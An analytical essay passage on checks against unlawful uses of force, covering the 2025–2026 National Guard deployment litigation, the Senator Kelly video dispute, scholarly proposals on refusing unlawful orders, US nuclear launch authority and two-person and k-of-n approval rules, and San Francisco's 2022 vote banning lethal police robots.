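Governor Gavin Newsom sued within days. On 12 June Judge Charles Breyer in San Francisco ordered the administration to return command of the soldiers to Newsom, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order that evening. A week later, in *Newsom v. Trump*, three of its judges let Trump keep command while the case continued. They rejected the government's claim that no court could review the president's decision, but held that review must be "highly deferential". Under that standard, they thought Trump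 had probably been entitled to find that he could not execute the laws with the regular forces.

The judges did not decide what the soldiers could do once in the city, as USAfrica's *Appeals court lets Trump retain control of California National Guard* (2025) reports. Breyer held a trial on that question and ruled in September that the deployment had violated the Posse Comitatus Act. The appeals court also put that ruling on hold, and in October it declined to rehear the June decision with a larger panel.

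Three other Ninth Circuit judges used the June decision as precedent when they sided with Trump in the Portland case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026), they relied partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false. Deference makes such errors more dangerous because judges who mostly accept the president's account of the facts are unlikely to notice when it is false.

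Trump wanted troops to protect immigration agents and detention facilities around Chicago. A district judge blocked the deployment, and an appeals panel of judges appointed by three different presidents found too little evidence to justify it, even after giving the president deference. The administration asked the Supreme Court to lift the block while the case went on, but the court refused on 23 December 2025 in an unsigned order, *Trump v. Illinois*. WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025) reports that this was one of only a few emergency rulings against Trump since his return to office.

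The decision depended on what "regular forces" meant. The government argued that it meant civilian federal officers, such as immigration agents. Martin Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown, had argued to the court that it meant the regular military, and the majority thought he was probably right. On that reading, a president can use this part of section 12406 only where the regular military is legally allowed to execute the laws but is unable to. The Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids soldiers to execute the laws, so the government had to identify some other legal authority for them to do so in Illinois, and the majority found that it had not.

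The government also claimed that the president has an inherent power to protect federal staff and buildings. But the government had long argued that the Posse Comitatus Act does not bar soldiers from doing this, because such protection is not "executing the laws". The majority reasoned that, if so, this protection could hardly count as executing the laws under section 12406.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the court had gone beyond the question the administration put to it, and thought the inherent power was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but pointed out that a president who cannot use the Guard to protect federal buildings may send regular soldiers instead. Trump had already sent hundreds of marines to Los Angeles in June, and governors have no command over marines.

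Although the order was preliminary, the administration agreed to leave in place a further order from Breyer returning the California Guard to the state. The Ninth Circuit lifted its pause on 31 December, as Bloomberg Law's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom's Control* (2025) reports, and Newsom regained command. Earlier that month, the soldiers had received orders to leave Los Angeles. Trump also announced that he was removing the Guard from Chicago and Portland.

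On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided the California appeal. The same three judges who had sided with Trump in June 2025 ruled against him by two to one. They followed the Supreme Court on "regular forces". The majority then defined a rebellion as a "violent, armed, organized, open and avowed uprising" against the government as a whole, and found that sporadic attacks during protests did not qualify. It thought the government's looser definitions would let a president call up troops against almost any resistance, including peaceful protest. According to RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026), the majority also held that Trump had taken Congress's constitutional power to call state militias into federal service and had violated California's rights as a state.

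The administration had tried to drop the appeal before the judges ruled. The majority refused because both sides had fully argued the case and it did not want a litigant to escape an unfavorable precedent and keep the argument for later. According to Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*, Judge Mark Bennett dissented because he thought the court should not have ruled at all, so his dissent was not a defense of the deployment. The decision binds later Ninth Circuit panels. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, considers it an important decision on whether judges can review a president's use of emergency powers to police with soldiers.

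### Memphis and Washington

These rulings give little protection to a city whose governor agrees with the president. In Memphis, Governor Bill Lee deployed the Tennessee Guard at Trump's request. The soldiers stayed under state command, so neither section 12406 nor the Posse Comitatus Act applied. The local and state politicians who sued in October 2025 therefore had to rely on state law.

Tennessee law allows such a deployment only in a grave emergency or disaster, or when local officials ask for it. On 17 November, a state judge found that none of these conditions existed and that Lee had no authority to send the soldiers, according to *Tennessee court blocks National Guard deployment in Memphis* (News, 2025). She suspended her order so that the state could appeal, and the soldiers stayed in Memphis as the appeal began.

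Washington, D.C., has no governor to object to a deployment. A federal judge found the deployment there unlawful in November 2025, but an appeals court let it continue. The deployment was still under way in October 2026, under a different legal provision from the one used in California, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump's California National Guard deployment unlawful*.

Whether soldiers stayed on the streets thus depended more on which order was in force during the appeal than on who eventually won. In Chicago the order blocking the deployment stayed in force, so the deployment could not go ahead. In Los Angeles the soldiers remained under Trump's command for about six months, and the ruling that he had taken command illegally came about ten months after they left the city. That ruling makes a repeat in California harder. But if a president used troops to interfere with an election,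 a ruling that took 16 months would come too late.

### How a judgment reaches a soldier

Judge Breyer directed his June 2025 restraining order at the president, the secretary of defense and the Defense Department, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). To reach troops on the street, such an order has to pass from the government's lawyers to the Pentagon, then to the military command for North America, and down through the task force to a lieutenant who tells the soldiers to pack up. The soldiers receive the ruling as an order from a superior, and if an official along the way reads it too narrowly or delays it, they may never know.

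Under the federal court rules, an injunction also binds the officers, agents and employees of the parties it names, once they have actual notice of it. A soldier who has read the ruling therefore cannot assume that it binds only the Pentagon. But a news report of a ruling is a poor reason to leave a post, because the order may not be in effect. Breyer's order was due to take effect at noon the next day, and the Ninth Circuit paused it before then. A soldier who went home on hearing the news would have been absent without leave and wrong about what the law required that night.

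If officials refuse to comply with a court order, the judge can hold them in contempt and fine or jail them until they do. Federal marshals enforce these penalties. A statute requires them to carry out federal court orders, but the Marshals Service is part of the Justice Department and reports to the attorney general, whom the president can dismiss. A marshal ordered to arrest a cabinet member might therefore receive a contrary order from his superiors.

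Judges can appoint someone other than a marshal to serve court papers, and a private lawyer to prosecute criminal contempt if the Justice Department declines, but neither would have any armed force to call on. The president can also pardon criminal contempt, as the Supreme Court held in 1925. Fines and detention meant to make an official comply are harder for him to undo, but someone still has to collect the fine or make the arrest.

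The Guard cases did not test these powers, because the administration appealed its losses, often won a stay and eventually withdrew. A government that expects a higher court to side with it has little reason to defy a lower one. The administration's withdrawal after the Supreme Court's ruling is better evidence that it would obey, but keeping soldiers near Chicago probably mattered much less to Trump than staying in office would matter to a president who had lost an election.

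### The video and Senator Kelly

In November 2025, while these cases were in the courts, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or in intelligence addressed the troops in a video. Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin and Representatives Jason Crow, Maggie Goodlander, Chris Deluzio and Chrissy Houlahan warned of threats to the Constitution "from right here at home". They told service members that nobody has to "carry out orders that violate the law", according to Bowden in *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's plan to punish Mark Kelly*.

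They named no unlawful orders, but the Guard deployments were in dispute, and American forces were attacking boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that the administration suspected of carrying drugs. *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026) reports that the head of the US Southern Command and the British government were among those who questioned whether the strikes were legal. Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death", according to The Daily Beast's *Bush Judge Humiliates Pentagon Pete Over Plot Against War Hero*.

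Kelly, a retired navy captain, still draws military retirement pay, which gave the Pentagon leverage over him. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured him and began proceedings to lower his retired rank, which would have reduced his pay. Hegseth argued in his letter that Kelly had gone beyond teaching the law in the abstract, and that his conduct as a whole, including his statements that particular operations were illegal, showed that he meant to get troops to refuse lawful orders. Kelly's lawyers answered that he had only restated settled military law. They also cited a 2016 speech by Hegseth himself, according to Rizzo, in *Judge halts Hegseth's bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*.

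Jason Smith, a professor at the National War College, makes a more careful version of the complaint in *Military Neutrality Is Fidelity* (2025). He thinks that when such a warning implies that unlawful orders are already coming, it leaves soldiers guessing which orders are meant and afraid of being punished later if they comply. This is a fair criticism of a message that named no orders, but the six could hardly have named any without giving Hegseth better evidence that they were urging troops to refuse particular operations.

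On 10 February a Washington grand jury refused to indict the six. Two days later Judge Richard Leon barred Hegseth from enforcing the censure and stopped the proceedings over Kelly's rank. To maintain discipline, courts allow the military to restrict what serving members say, but Leon found that no court had extended this to retired members, let alone to a senator who oversees the military. He also cited a brief from former senior officers, who said many veterans were already keeping quiet for fear of retaliation (Cole 2026, *Judge says Pete Hegseth is unlawfully retaliating against Sen. Mark Kelly*).

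The administration appealed. At the hearing in May 2026, two of the three judges were plainly skeptical of its case, while Judge Karen Henderson seemed somewhat sympathetic. The appeal was still pending in mid-September, according to RadarOnline. In November, KJZZ's *Sen. Kelly marks 1 year since he told service members they can* (2026) reported that Kelly complained Trump was now threatening more members of Congress with prosecution.

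A final victory for Kelly would protect retired officers who tell soldiers about the law. It would not give soldiers on duty any new grounds to refuse orders, and an active officer who repeated the message in uniform could not rely on Leon's reasoning.

### Soldiers as the last check on a president

The legal scholar Anthony Ghiotto thinks soldiers need much more help than a reminder. His *(Un)lawful Orders* starts from *Trump v. United States*, the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity. A president cannot be prosecuted for using his core constitutional powers and is presumed immune for his other official acts. This protects him personally but does not make his orders lawful. Ghiotto argues that if the fear of prosecution no longer restrains a president, the last restraint should be soldiers' duty to refuse unlawful orders.

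Ghiotto tests this on a president who loses an election and refuses to leave. As protests spread, the president invokes the Insurrection Act, declares that his opponent is the root cause of an insurgency, and orders a navy commando unit to kill him. By the time the order arrives, it has what Ghiotto calls a "gloss of lawfulness", because the president has claimed constitutional authority and cited a statute to support it, and the executive's lawyers may have added an opinion.

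The commando's officer must then decide whether the order is manifestly illegal, usually without legal training. Military lawyers can advise, but they have limited authority and may worry about their own careers. An officer who wrongly refuses an order also risks serious punishment. Ghiotto cites a serviceman who refused an anthrax vaccination because he thought the order unlawful. A court-martial sentenced him to 30 days' confinement, reduction to the lowest rank and a bad-conduct discharge. Ghiotto fears that such incentives could make the military "the vanguard of a presidential coup".

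An assassination may be too easy a case for his argument, since an ordinary person would probably recognize the killing of a politician as murder whatever the lawyers wrote. A lawyer's gloss should be more persuasive when the order looks routine, as in Los Angeles. In June 2025 three federal judges with full legal arguments in front of them thought Trump had probably acted lawfully. Two of them held the opposite 16 months later, after the Supreme Court had explained what "regular forces" meant. Guard soldiers sent to Los Angeles could not have been expected to work out for themselves whether the order was lawful.

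Ghiotto's proposals include a new executive order, more independence for military lawyers, and legislation that would make it harder to make an unlawful order look lawful. The executive order is the weakest proposal, because the president it is meant to restrain could revoke it.

Maurer shares the worry about immunity and describes the presidency as "functionally an elected monarchy, albeit a limited one". If a president does not care about impeachment, re-election or his reputation, only the officials who carry out his orders can restrain him. Maurer points to 2020, when senior officers firmly resisted Trump's wish to use troops to control unrest and provide election security, because they thought the plans violated the freedoms of speech and assembly.

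He is also uneasy about that resistance, so he wants Congress to pass a law protecting commanders who defy an order. The law would have to restrain the president and give officers a procedure clear enough to make such confrontations rarer. Generals who defied an order would then be using an exception that elected politicians had already approved. But a president who disliked the law could veto it, and Congress would then normally need two thirds of both houses to pass it.

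Generals who use their own judgment do not always choose restraint. Maurer discusses General Douglas MacArthur, who in 1932 led troops against the "Bonus Army", First World War veterans camped in Washington to demand early payment of a bonus. By most accounts, President Hoover sent word that the troops should not cross the river to the main camp, but MacArthur crossed it anyway.

Smith rejects all officer-led resistance to lawful orders. Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of secular democracy and carried out repeated coups in its name. Officers in Egypt and Thailand also claimed to be defending democracy when they seized power. He argues that these takeovers weakened democracy in all three countries. He accepts that officers must refuse plainly unlawful orders. When the law is unclear, he wants them to take legal advice, ask for clarification in writing, raise the matter with their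 superiors and civilian officials, and resign if necessary. He calls this structured dissent. He rules out quiet disobedience and deliberate delay because they are covert and teach subordinates to do the same.

Smith applies his rule to what he calls a South Korea-type scenario, in which soldiers are sent into the Capitol. He says they should protect the legislators' ability to meet, ask for written clarification and seek a court ruling as quickly as possible. In Seoul, Colonel Kim Moon-sang did something similar when he asked what the helicopter flights were for. But other soldiers helped the assembly by moving slowly without saying why, which Smith would forbid, and a court could hardly have ruled before the assembly voted. Under Smith's procedure, officers would also have to take their doubts to the people who gave the order and to lawyers whom the defense secretary can fire.

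Smith's argument is much stronger once a court has ruled. He thinks the military must obey injunctions, and an officer who obeys one is deferring to the institution that decides such disputes instead of acting on his own view of the Constitution. Congress could write this duty into Maurer's statute without inviting generals to become guardians of democracy. It would also need to give commanders a way to learn directly from the court that an injunction is in force, since they now depend on the Pentagon to tell them.

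## American nuclear command: checking who gives the order, not whether it is lawful

A National Guard lieutenant in Los Angeles could read about a court ruling on his phone, but an American missile officer works in an underground capsule and would receive a launch order as a coded message of about 150 characters. Over some eighty years, engineers and planners have given that officer very reliable ways to check that the message comes from the president, but no way to check that the president's order is lawful.

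### Presidential authority

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, he may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him.

This power began partly as a check on the military. After the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the armed forces planned to deploy a third bomb on 19 August. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) recounts that President Truman learned of the plan and told military leaders not to use another atomic weapon without his explicit approval. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted the rule that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The rule secured civilian control only in a narrow sense, because it gave Congress and the courts no part in the decision.

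Later presidents delegated some of the power back to the generals. *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Knight-Boyle, 2025), describes how President Eisenhower allowed air defense forces in 1956 to use nuclear weapons against enemy bombers without asking him first. By 1959, certain commanders could also respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in 1961 that such a commander could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if faced with a substantial Russian military action.

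Until 1968, standing orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. President Johnson changed those orders. The last formal delegation of authority to use nuclear weapons seems to have ended in 1992, by which time better communications had made delegation less necessary. Presidents delegated this authority in secret instructions that the public learned about decades later, so for much of the Cold War few people outside the government knew who could order a nuclear strike.

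### From the president's card to the launch key

The political scientist Peter Feaver describes two ways a launch order could come about, with the military waking the president or the president waking the military. In the first case, the military might be warning of a Russian attack. The missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive, or half that from a submarine near the coast, and some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. In the second case, there may be no deadline.

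A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", which holds communications equipment and a list of prepared strikes. The president identifies himself to a command center at the Pentagon by a code on a plastic card, the "biscuit". This code, often called the nuclear code, only confirms that the caller is the president and does not unlock anything. The card is also easy to mislay. After the attempt on President Reagan's life in 1981, the FBI recovered his from a hospital trash can.

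The command center turns the order into an encrypted message containing its own authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. Crews compare the authentication codes with a sealed card from their safe. At a land-based Minuteman missile site, the two officers on duty then enable the missiles, which an officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares to cocking a pistol. Both officers must turn their keys to fire. On a submarine, a launch reportedly needs four people.

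| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential authority | A general starting a nuclear war on his own judgment | A president doing so |
| Authentication | An order from an impostor | An unlawful order from the real president |
| Coded locks | A crew or a thief using a weapon without the code | Any order that arrives with the code |
| Two-person rule | One officer acting alone | Two officers conspiring, or both obeying the same unlawful order |

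Authentication also has to start with someone everyone else trusts, as the security specialist Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Authenticating the Authenticators* (2011). In this chain, that person is the president.

### The disputed zeros

A coded lock restrains people only if they do not have the code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and later a Princeton researcher, claimed that from 1962 to 1977 the missiles' unlock code was eight zeros and that every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Air Force, when asked by a congressional committee, denied ever using such a code to enable a Minuteman missile.

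In a written reply, Blair (2015) cited a 1973 technical manual, which said the switches on the unlocking panel stood at 00000000 "under normal conditions". Crews may only have left them at zero in peacetime, but Blair added that the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. His best evidence is the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. It records a 1977 program to remove the code from the launch centers, so that crews would have to receive it with the launch order. Even if the Air Force is right about the zeros, the history supports Blair's larger claim that crews previously had everything they needed to launch.

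The command made the change to save money. It wanted fewer crew members, so each would have to go on duty more often. To give them some relief, it decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. That weakened the two-person rule, and the new lock was meant to compensate. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along.

### Two officers, and k of n

Suppose each of two officers has a 1 percent chance of joining an unauthorized launch. If they decide independently, the chance that both join is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

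Now suppose that one superior picked both officers, and that there is a 1 percent chance he is a plotter. A plotter picks two people who will act wrongly for him, while an honest superior picks two who never would. Each officer still has a 1 percent chance of acting wrongly, but they now always do so together, so the chance that both do is also 1 percent and the second officer adds no protection.

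Most real pairs fall between these cases. If *p* is each officer's chance of acting wrongly and *r* is the correlation between them, the chance that both act wrongly is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 1 in 100, a correlation of only 0.1 raises that chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Training officers separately and having different offices appoint them may therefore help more than adding a third officer from the same source.

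The two-person rule is a special case of approval by *k* of *n* people. If each person has a chance *p* of approving wrongly, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* of them do so is the sum of C(*n*,*i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*i*) for *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*,*i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. A rightful order fails if fewer than *k* people are available to approve it. The table assumes that each person has a 1 percent chance of approving wrongly and, separately, a 10 percent chance of being unreachable.

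| Approvals needed | Chance of wrongful approval | Chance that a rightful order fails | Refusals needed to block an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 19 in 100 | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 2,200 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 120 | 3 |

Requiring three of five people to approve an order is better than requiring two of two, both at preventing wrongful approval and at letting rightful orders through. But one person can block an order under the two-of-two rule, while blocking it under the three-of-five rule takes three. Proposals to split control of AI forces among several officials involve the same choice.

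The Minuteman force's launch rule makes it very hard for officers to stop a launch by refusing. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and votes from two crews are enough to launch. Knight-Boyle points out that six officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. To stop them, at least one officer in each of four crews would have to refuse. If every officer independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing, each crew would vote to launch a quarter of the time, and the squadron would still launch 37 percent of the time. The rule makes sense if an enemy attack may already have destroyed some crews.

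The crews would not decide independently anyway, because they all receive the same message and none of them learns why the president sent it. Having more officers check the codes only repeats the same check. Strategic Command, which now runs the nuclear forces, also tests whether crews obey. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, it measures the probability that crews will receive a valid message and carry out every step. A crew that refused on legal grounds would lower that probability as much as one that missed the message.

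### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to be a missile officer. After a class he asked his teacher how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him for asking. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* reports that Hering later said he had assumed checks and balances kept one man from ordering a launch on a whim. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that Hering also wanted to know whether the order would be legal and properly considered.

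The Air Force had a serious reason to worry about such an officer. If crews stopped to judge the president's state of mind, an enemy might doubt that the missiles would be launched, and an officer underground could not judge it well anyway. But Hering's question deserved an answer, because military law requires officers to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and the Air Force was putting him where he could hardly recognize one.

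Officially, other people check the law before the message goes out. Lawyers review the prepared strikes against the law of armed conflict, which requires attacks to be necessary and proportionate and to distinguish soldiers from civilians. When the president wants to order a strike, the command center convenes a decision conference to authenticate the order. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2019 to 2023, explains in *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi* (2021) that the defense secretary, the chairman and legal counsel take part and also discuss whether the order is legal and proportionate.

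Robert Kehler, a general who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called unexpectedly about nuclear weapons, he would first say he needed more information rather than refuse. He finds it implausible that officers would simply carry out an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

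These checks are probably good protection against a president who wants to start a nuclear war in peacetime. They are much weaker in wartime, when there is a plausible reason for almost any strike. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, told Knight-Boyle that a strike that kills 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if planners could show the lawyers that it would save 170 million Americans. Weaver is not very worried about a president who suddenly goes mad, but he sees little protection against one who is erratic in a war.

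The legal review also focuses far more on how a strike would be carried out than on whether Congress has approved the war. The Congressional Research Service finds no legal barrier to a president's using nuclear weapons first, apart from the law of armed conflict. An officer who objected that Congress had not voted would therefore be relying on a disputed reading of the Constitution, in a conversation that might last a few minutes.

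### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

Twice, senior officials who distrusted a president reportedly stepped into this chain themselves.

In 1974, President Nixon was close to losing office over Watergate and drinking heavily, and his aides feared he was becoming unstable. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the military to bring any emergency order, especially a nuclear one, to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger first, according to a press account in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016). The account calls the instruction "completely extralegal".

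The story rests largely on what Schlesinger and people around him said afterward. Time traces part of it to Joseph Laitin, a former White House press official. That spring he asked Schlesinger whether a president could authorize nuclear weapons without the defense secretary's knowledge, and whose orders would count if Nixon refused to leave office and called troops to Washington. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported the conversation in 1983. The Department of Defense's official history accepts that Schlesinger made sure Nixon gave the military no improper orders. But the History News Network finds no evidence, apart from Schlesinger's remarks, that Nixon or his staff considered using the military to stay in power.

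If Schlesinger only asked commanders to tell him about strange orders, he was protecting the chain of command, since a commander who receives an order that has bypassed the defense secretary should ask about it. In the usual account, however, he required approval, which changed the chain. It gave him a veto that no law or presidential directive had granted, and it gave another to Kissinger, who as secretary of state had no place in the military chain. Schlesinger may well have been right about the danger, but officers had no more legal basis for accepting his new rule than if he had been plotting. In Seoul in 2024, a defense minister rerouted orders to help a president override the legislature.

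Milley's case is better documented. On 8 January 2021, two days after President Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi phoned him to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. Milley answered that only the president could order a launch, but that he did not carry it out alone. Milley then called in several officers, including the command center's watch officer, to review the procedures. The Arms Control Association's *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control* quotes what he reportedly told them: "No matter what you're told, you do the procedure." He added that he was part of that procedure.

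PolitiFact reports that Senator Marco Rubio wanted Milley fired for threatening civilian control of the military, while President Biden expressed great confidence in him. In his *Statement of General Mark A. Milley* (2021), Milley denied to the Senate that he had tried to usurp authority or insert himself into the chain of command. He said he belonged to the "chain of communication", meaning that presidential directives and Pentagon rules gave him a role in relaying and discussing an order but no power to approve it.

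The documents he cites mostly support him. The decision conference was already required, and he was one of its main participants. Reminding officers to hold it protected the chain of command, because a president who skipped it would have bypassed the step where lawyers and the defense secretary could speak.

Milley's reported words went slightly further than the rules he cited. Under a plan that Trump had signed, communications between the president and the commanders pass through the chairman "unless otherwise directed", so a president could apparently leave the chairman out. If Trump had told the command center to do that, an officer who took "no matter what you're told" literally would have obeyed Milley over the president. Trump gave no such instruction. Milley's memorandum records that he told the acting defense secretary, Christopher Miller, about Pelosi's call, but it does not mention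 telling him about the meeting. Milley's actions would have been easier to defend if Miller had called the meeting.

Senator Edward Markey and Representative James McGovern went much further that day. They asked Miller and Milley to pledge to reject any order from Trump to use nuclear weapons, according to *Trump Should Not Be Able to Use Nuclear Weapons Due to Unfitness* (2021), from Senator Markey's office. The two legislators did not speak for Congress as a whole, and the pledge would have covered even a lawful response to a nuclear attack.

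In April 2026, during the war with Iran, a former CIA officer claimed that General Dan Caine, the current chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes. The White House called the claim false, and nobody has produced evidence for it, according to International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026).

### Human control in current law

Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, makes it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the policy covers how weapon systems function, how the military validates messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and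 quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links the last principle to a position that President Biden shared with China.

In an amendment called *Statement of Policy with Respect to Nuclear Weapons* (2024), Senators Markey, Bernie Sanders and two colleagues proposed keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, but the enacted policy requires human action only for executing them. Software may therefore play a larger part in detecting an attack and describing it to the president, although a wrong warning could lead him to give a disastrous order that every crew would correctly authenticate.

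The policy keeps people at the launch keys, so they could at least refuse an order. But it doesn't give them any more information about the order, and a policy statement does not by itself create a penalty for ignoring the policy.

### A second official, or Congress

Several proposals would add a check on legality or on the decision itself. Most apply only when the United States would use nuclear weapons first.

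A bill from Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would bar spending federal money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized such a strike. Sirota argues in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* that this would also help officers refuse, because they could ask for proof of the authorization. The bill's great advantage is that officers could check whether Congress had voted more easily than they could agree on whether a strike was proportionate. The military could authenticate a vote much as it now authenticates a president.

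Representative Scott Peters would instead have the defense secretary certify to Congress that an order for a first strike is valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the defense secretary certify that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. Both plans would have a specific official judge legality, but the president chooses and can dismiss that official, so the approvals would be correlated in the same way that made the second officer useless. The vice president might be a better choice, as an elected official whom the president cannot dismiss.

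The main objection to all these plans is that they could weaken deterrence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains that deterrence depends on the belief that American forces would retaliate as soon as the president gave a legal order. An enemy might be more tempted to attack if he expected officials to argue, or thought he could kill the official whose signature was required. Knight-Boyle adds that a second official might be unreachable, or might disagree with the president while missiles were on the way. She also doubts that the Constitution allows an unelected official to veto the commander in chief.

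This is a strong objection to requiring a second signature for retaliation. Letting any one of several officials sign would make it more likely that someone could be reached, but it would not create more time. The objection is much weaker for a first strike that the president has days to consider. The Los Angeles Times' *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) proposes prior consultation with congressional leaders for first use, with an exception for defeating a truly imminent nuclear attack. Such an exception would address much of the concern about speed, although someone would still have to decide whether it applied.

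The Markey–Lieu bill treats a strike as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have confirmed that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. If this means that warheads have landed, the president would need Congress's authorization to launch while enemy missiles were still in the air. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina want to end such launches on warning altogether, because the warning may be false. Weaver replies that if Russia and the United States both took their land-based missiles off alert, each would race to put them back on alert in a crisis and might be tempted to strike first.

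Congress legislates on nuclear forces when it wants to. The defense act for 2026 wrote a minimum of 400 deployed land-based missiles into permanent law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* But the Markey–Lieu bill had received no hearing by February 2026, Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button* reports.

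A president could require consultation without waiting for Congress, since the executive branch wrote the detailed procedures, including the decision conference. The same president or a successor could remove that requirement. Because most of the documents are secret, Congress might not learn of the change until someone had given an order under the new rules.

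## Automated policing and debt enforcement: who can change the rules

Like the nuclear forces, civilian agencies have rules for their machines, including those they use on the public, such as police robots, face-recognition apps and programs that issue debt notices. In San Francisco, changing the rules requires a public vote by the city's legislature. At the US Department of Homeland Security, a single official has been able to waive the rules since September 2026. In Australia, the government kept an automated debt scheme running for years while tribunal members were finding its method unlawful.

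### San Francisco's police robots

A 2021 California law, Assembly Bill 481, requires police forces to get their local legislature's approval for military-style equipment, and to get fresh approval before using equipment they already own in new ways. The law covers remote-controlled robots. San Francisco's police had 17, mostly for bomb disposal and looking into dangerous buildings, so in 2022 the department had to submit a policy on them to the Board of Supervisors, the city's 11-member legislature.

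The first draft of a San Francisco police policy did not mention robots, according to OPB's *San Francisco considers allowing law enforcement robots to use lethal force* (2022). Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee reviewing it, added a sentence: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." The police crossed it out and substituted a clause allowing robots to use deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and that danger outweighed any other option. Peskin told Mission Local (2022) that he let the draft go forward because the police had argued that lethal force might sometimes be the only option. Mission Local reported the clause the week before the full board was due to vote.

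The police could point to a precedent in Dallas, where in 2016 officers used a robot carrying explosives to kill a man who had shot five officers. They argued that there was no other way to engage him, GovTech reports. Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022) reports that San Francisco's assistant chief, David Lazar, gave the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas as another situation in which a robot might help. In both examples, the robot would spare an officer from walking into gunfire. An officer at a remote control also has more time to think than one under fire and could decide more carefully, but he is not in danger himself and so has less reason to kill.

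On 29 November 2022 the board tightened the wording and passed the ordinance. Only three senior officers could now authorize a robot to kill, and only after officers had tried other means or concluded that they would not work. The EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out that the word "or" let police use the robot without trying anything else first.

San Francisco ordinances need two votes on separate days. Before the second vote, opponents demonstrated outside City Hall, and the board changed its mind. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) records the votes:

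| Date | Question | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | Pass the ordinance with deadly force by robot allowed | 8–3 |
| 6 December | Replace the permission with a ban | 8–3 |
| 6 December | Pass the amended ordinance on first reading | 11–0 |
| 13 December | Final passage | 10–1 |

Three supervisors opposed adding the ban, though the press reported it as unanimous because of the 11–0 vote. Five of the eight who voted for the ordinance in November voted for the ban a week later. One of them, Gordon Mar, had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). The permission to use armed robots never took effect. The board sent the question back to committee, KQED reports, so a later board could still allow them.

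The ban reads: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." It is narrower than Peskin's original sentence because it does not prohibit force that is not deadly. It took effect on 22 January 2023, and the same sentence was still in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* as posted in May 2026. The department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations* (2026) has a broader rule against using drones, which the police use far more often, "as a force option."

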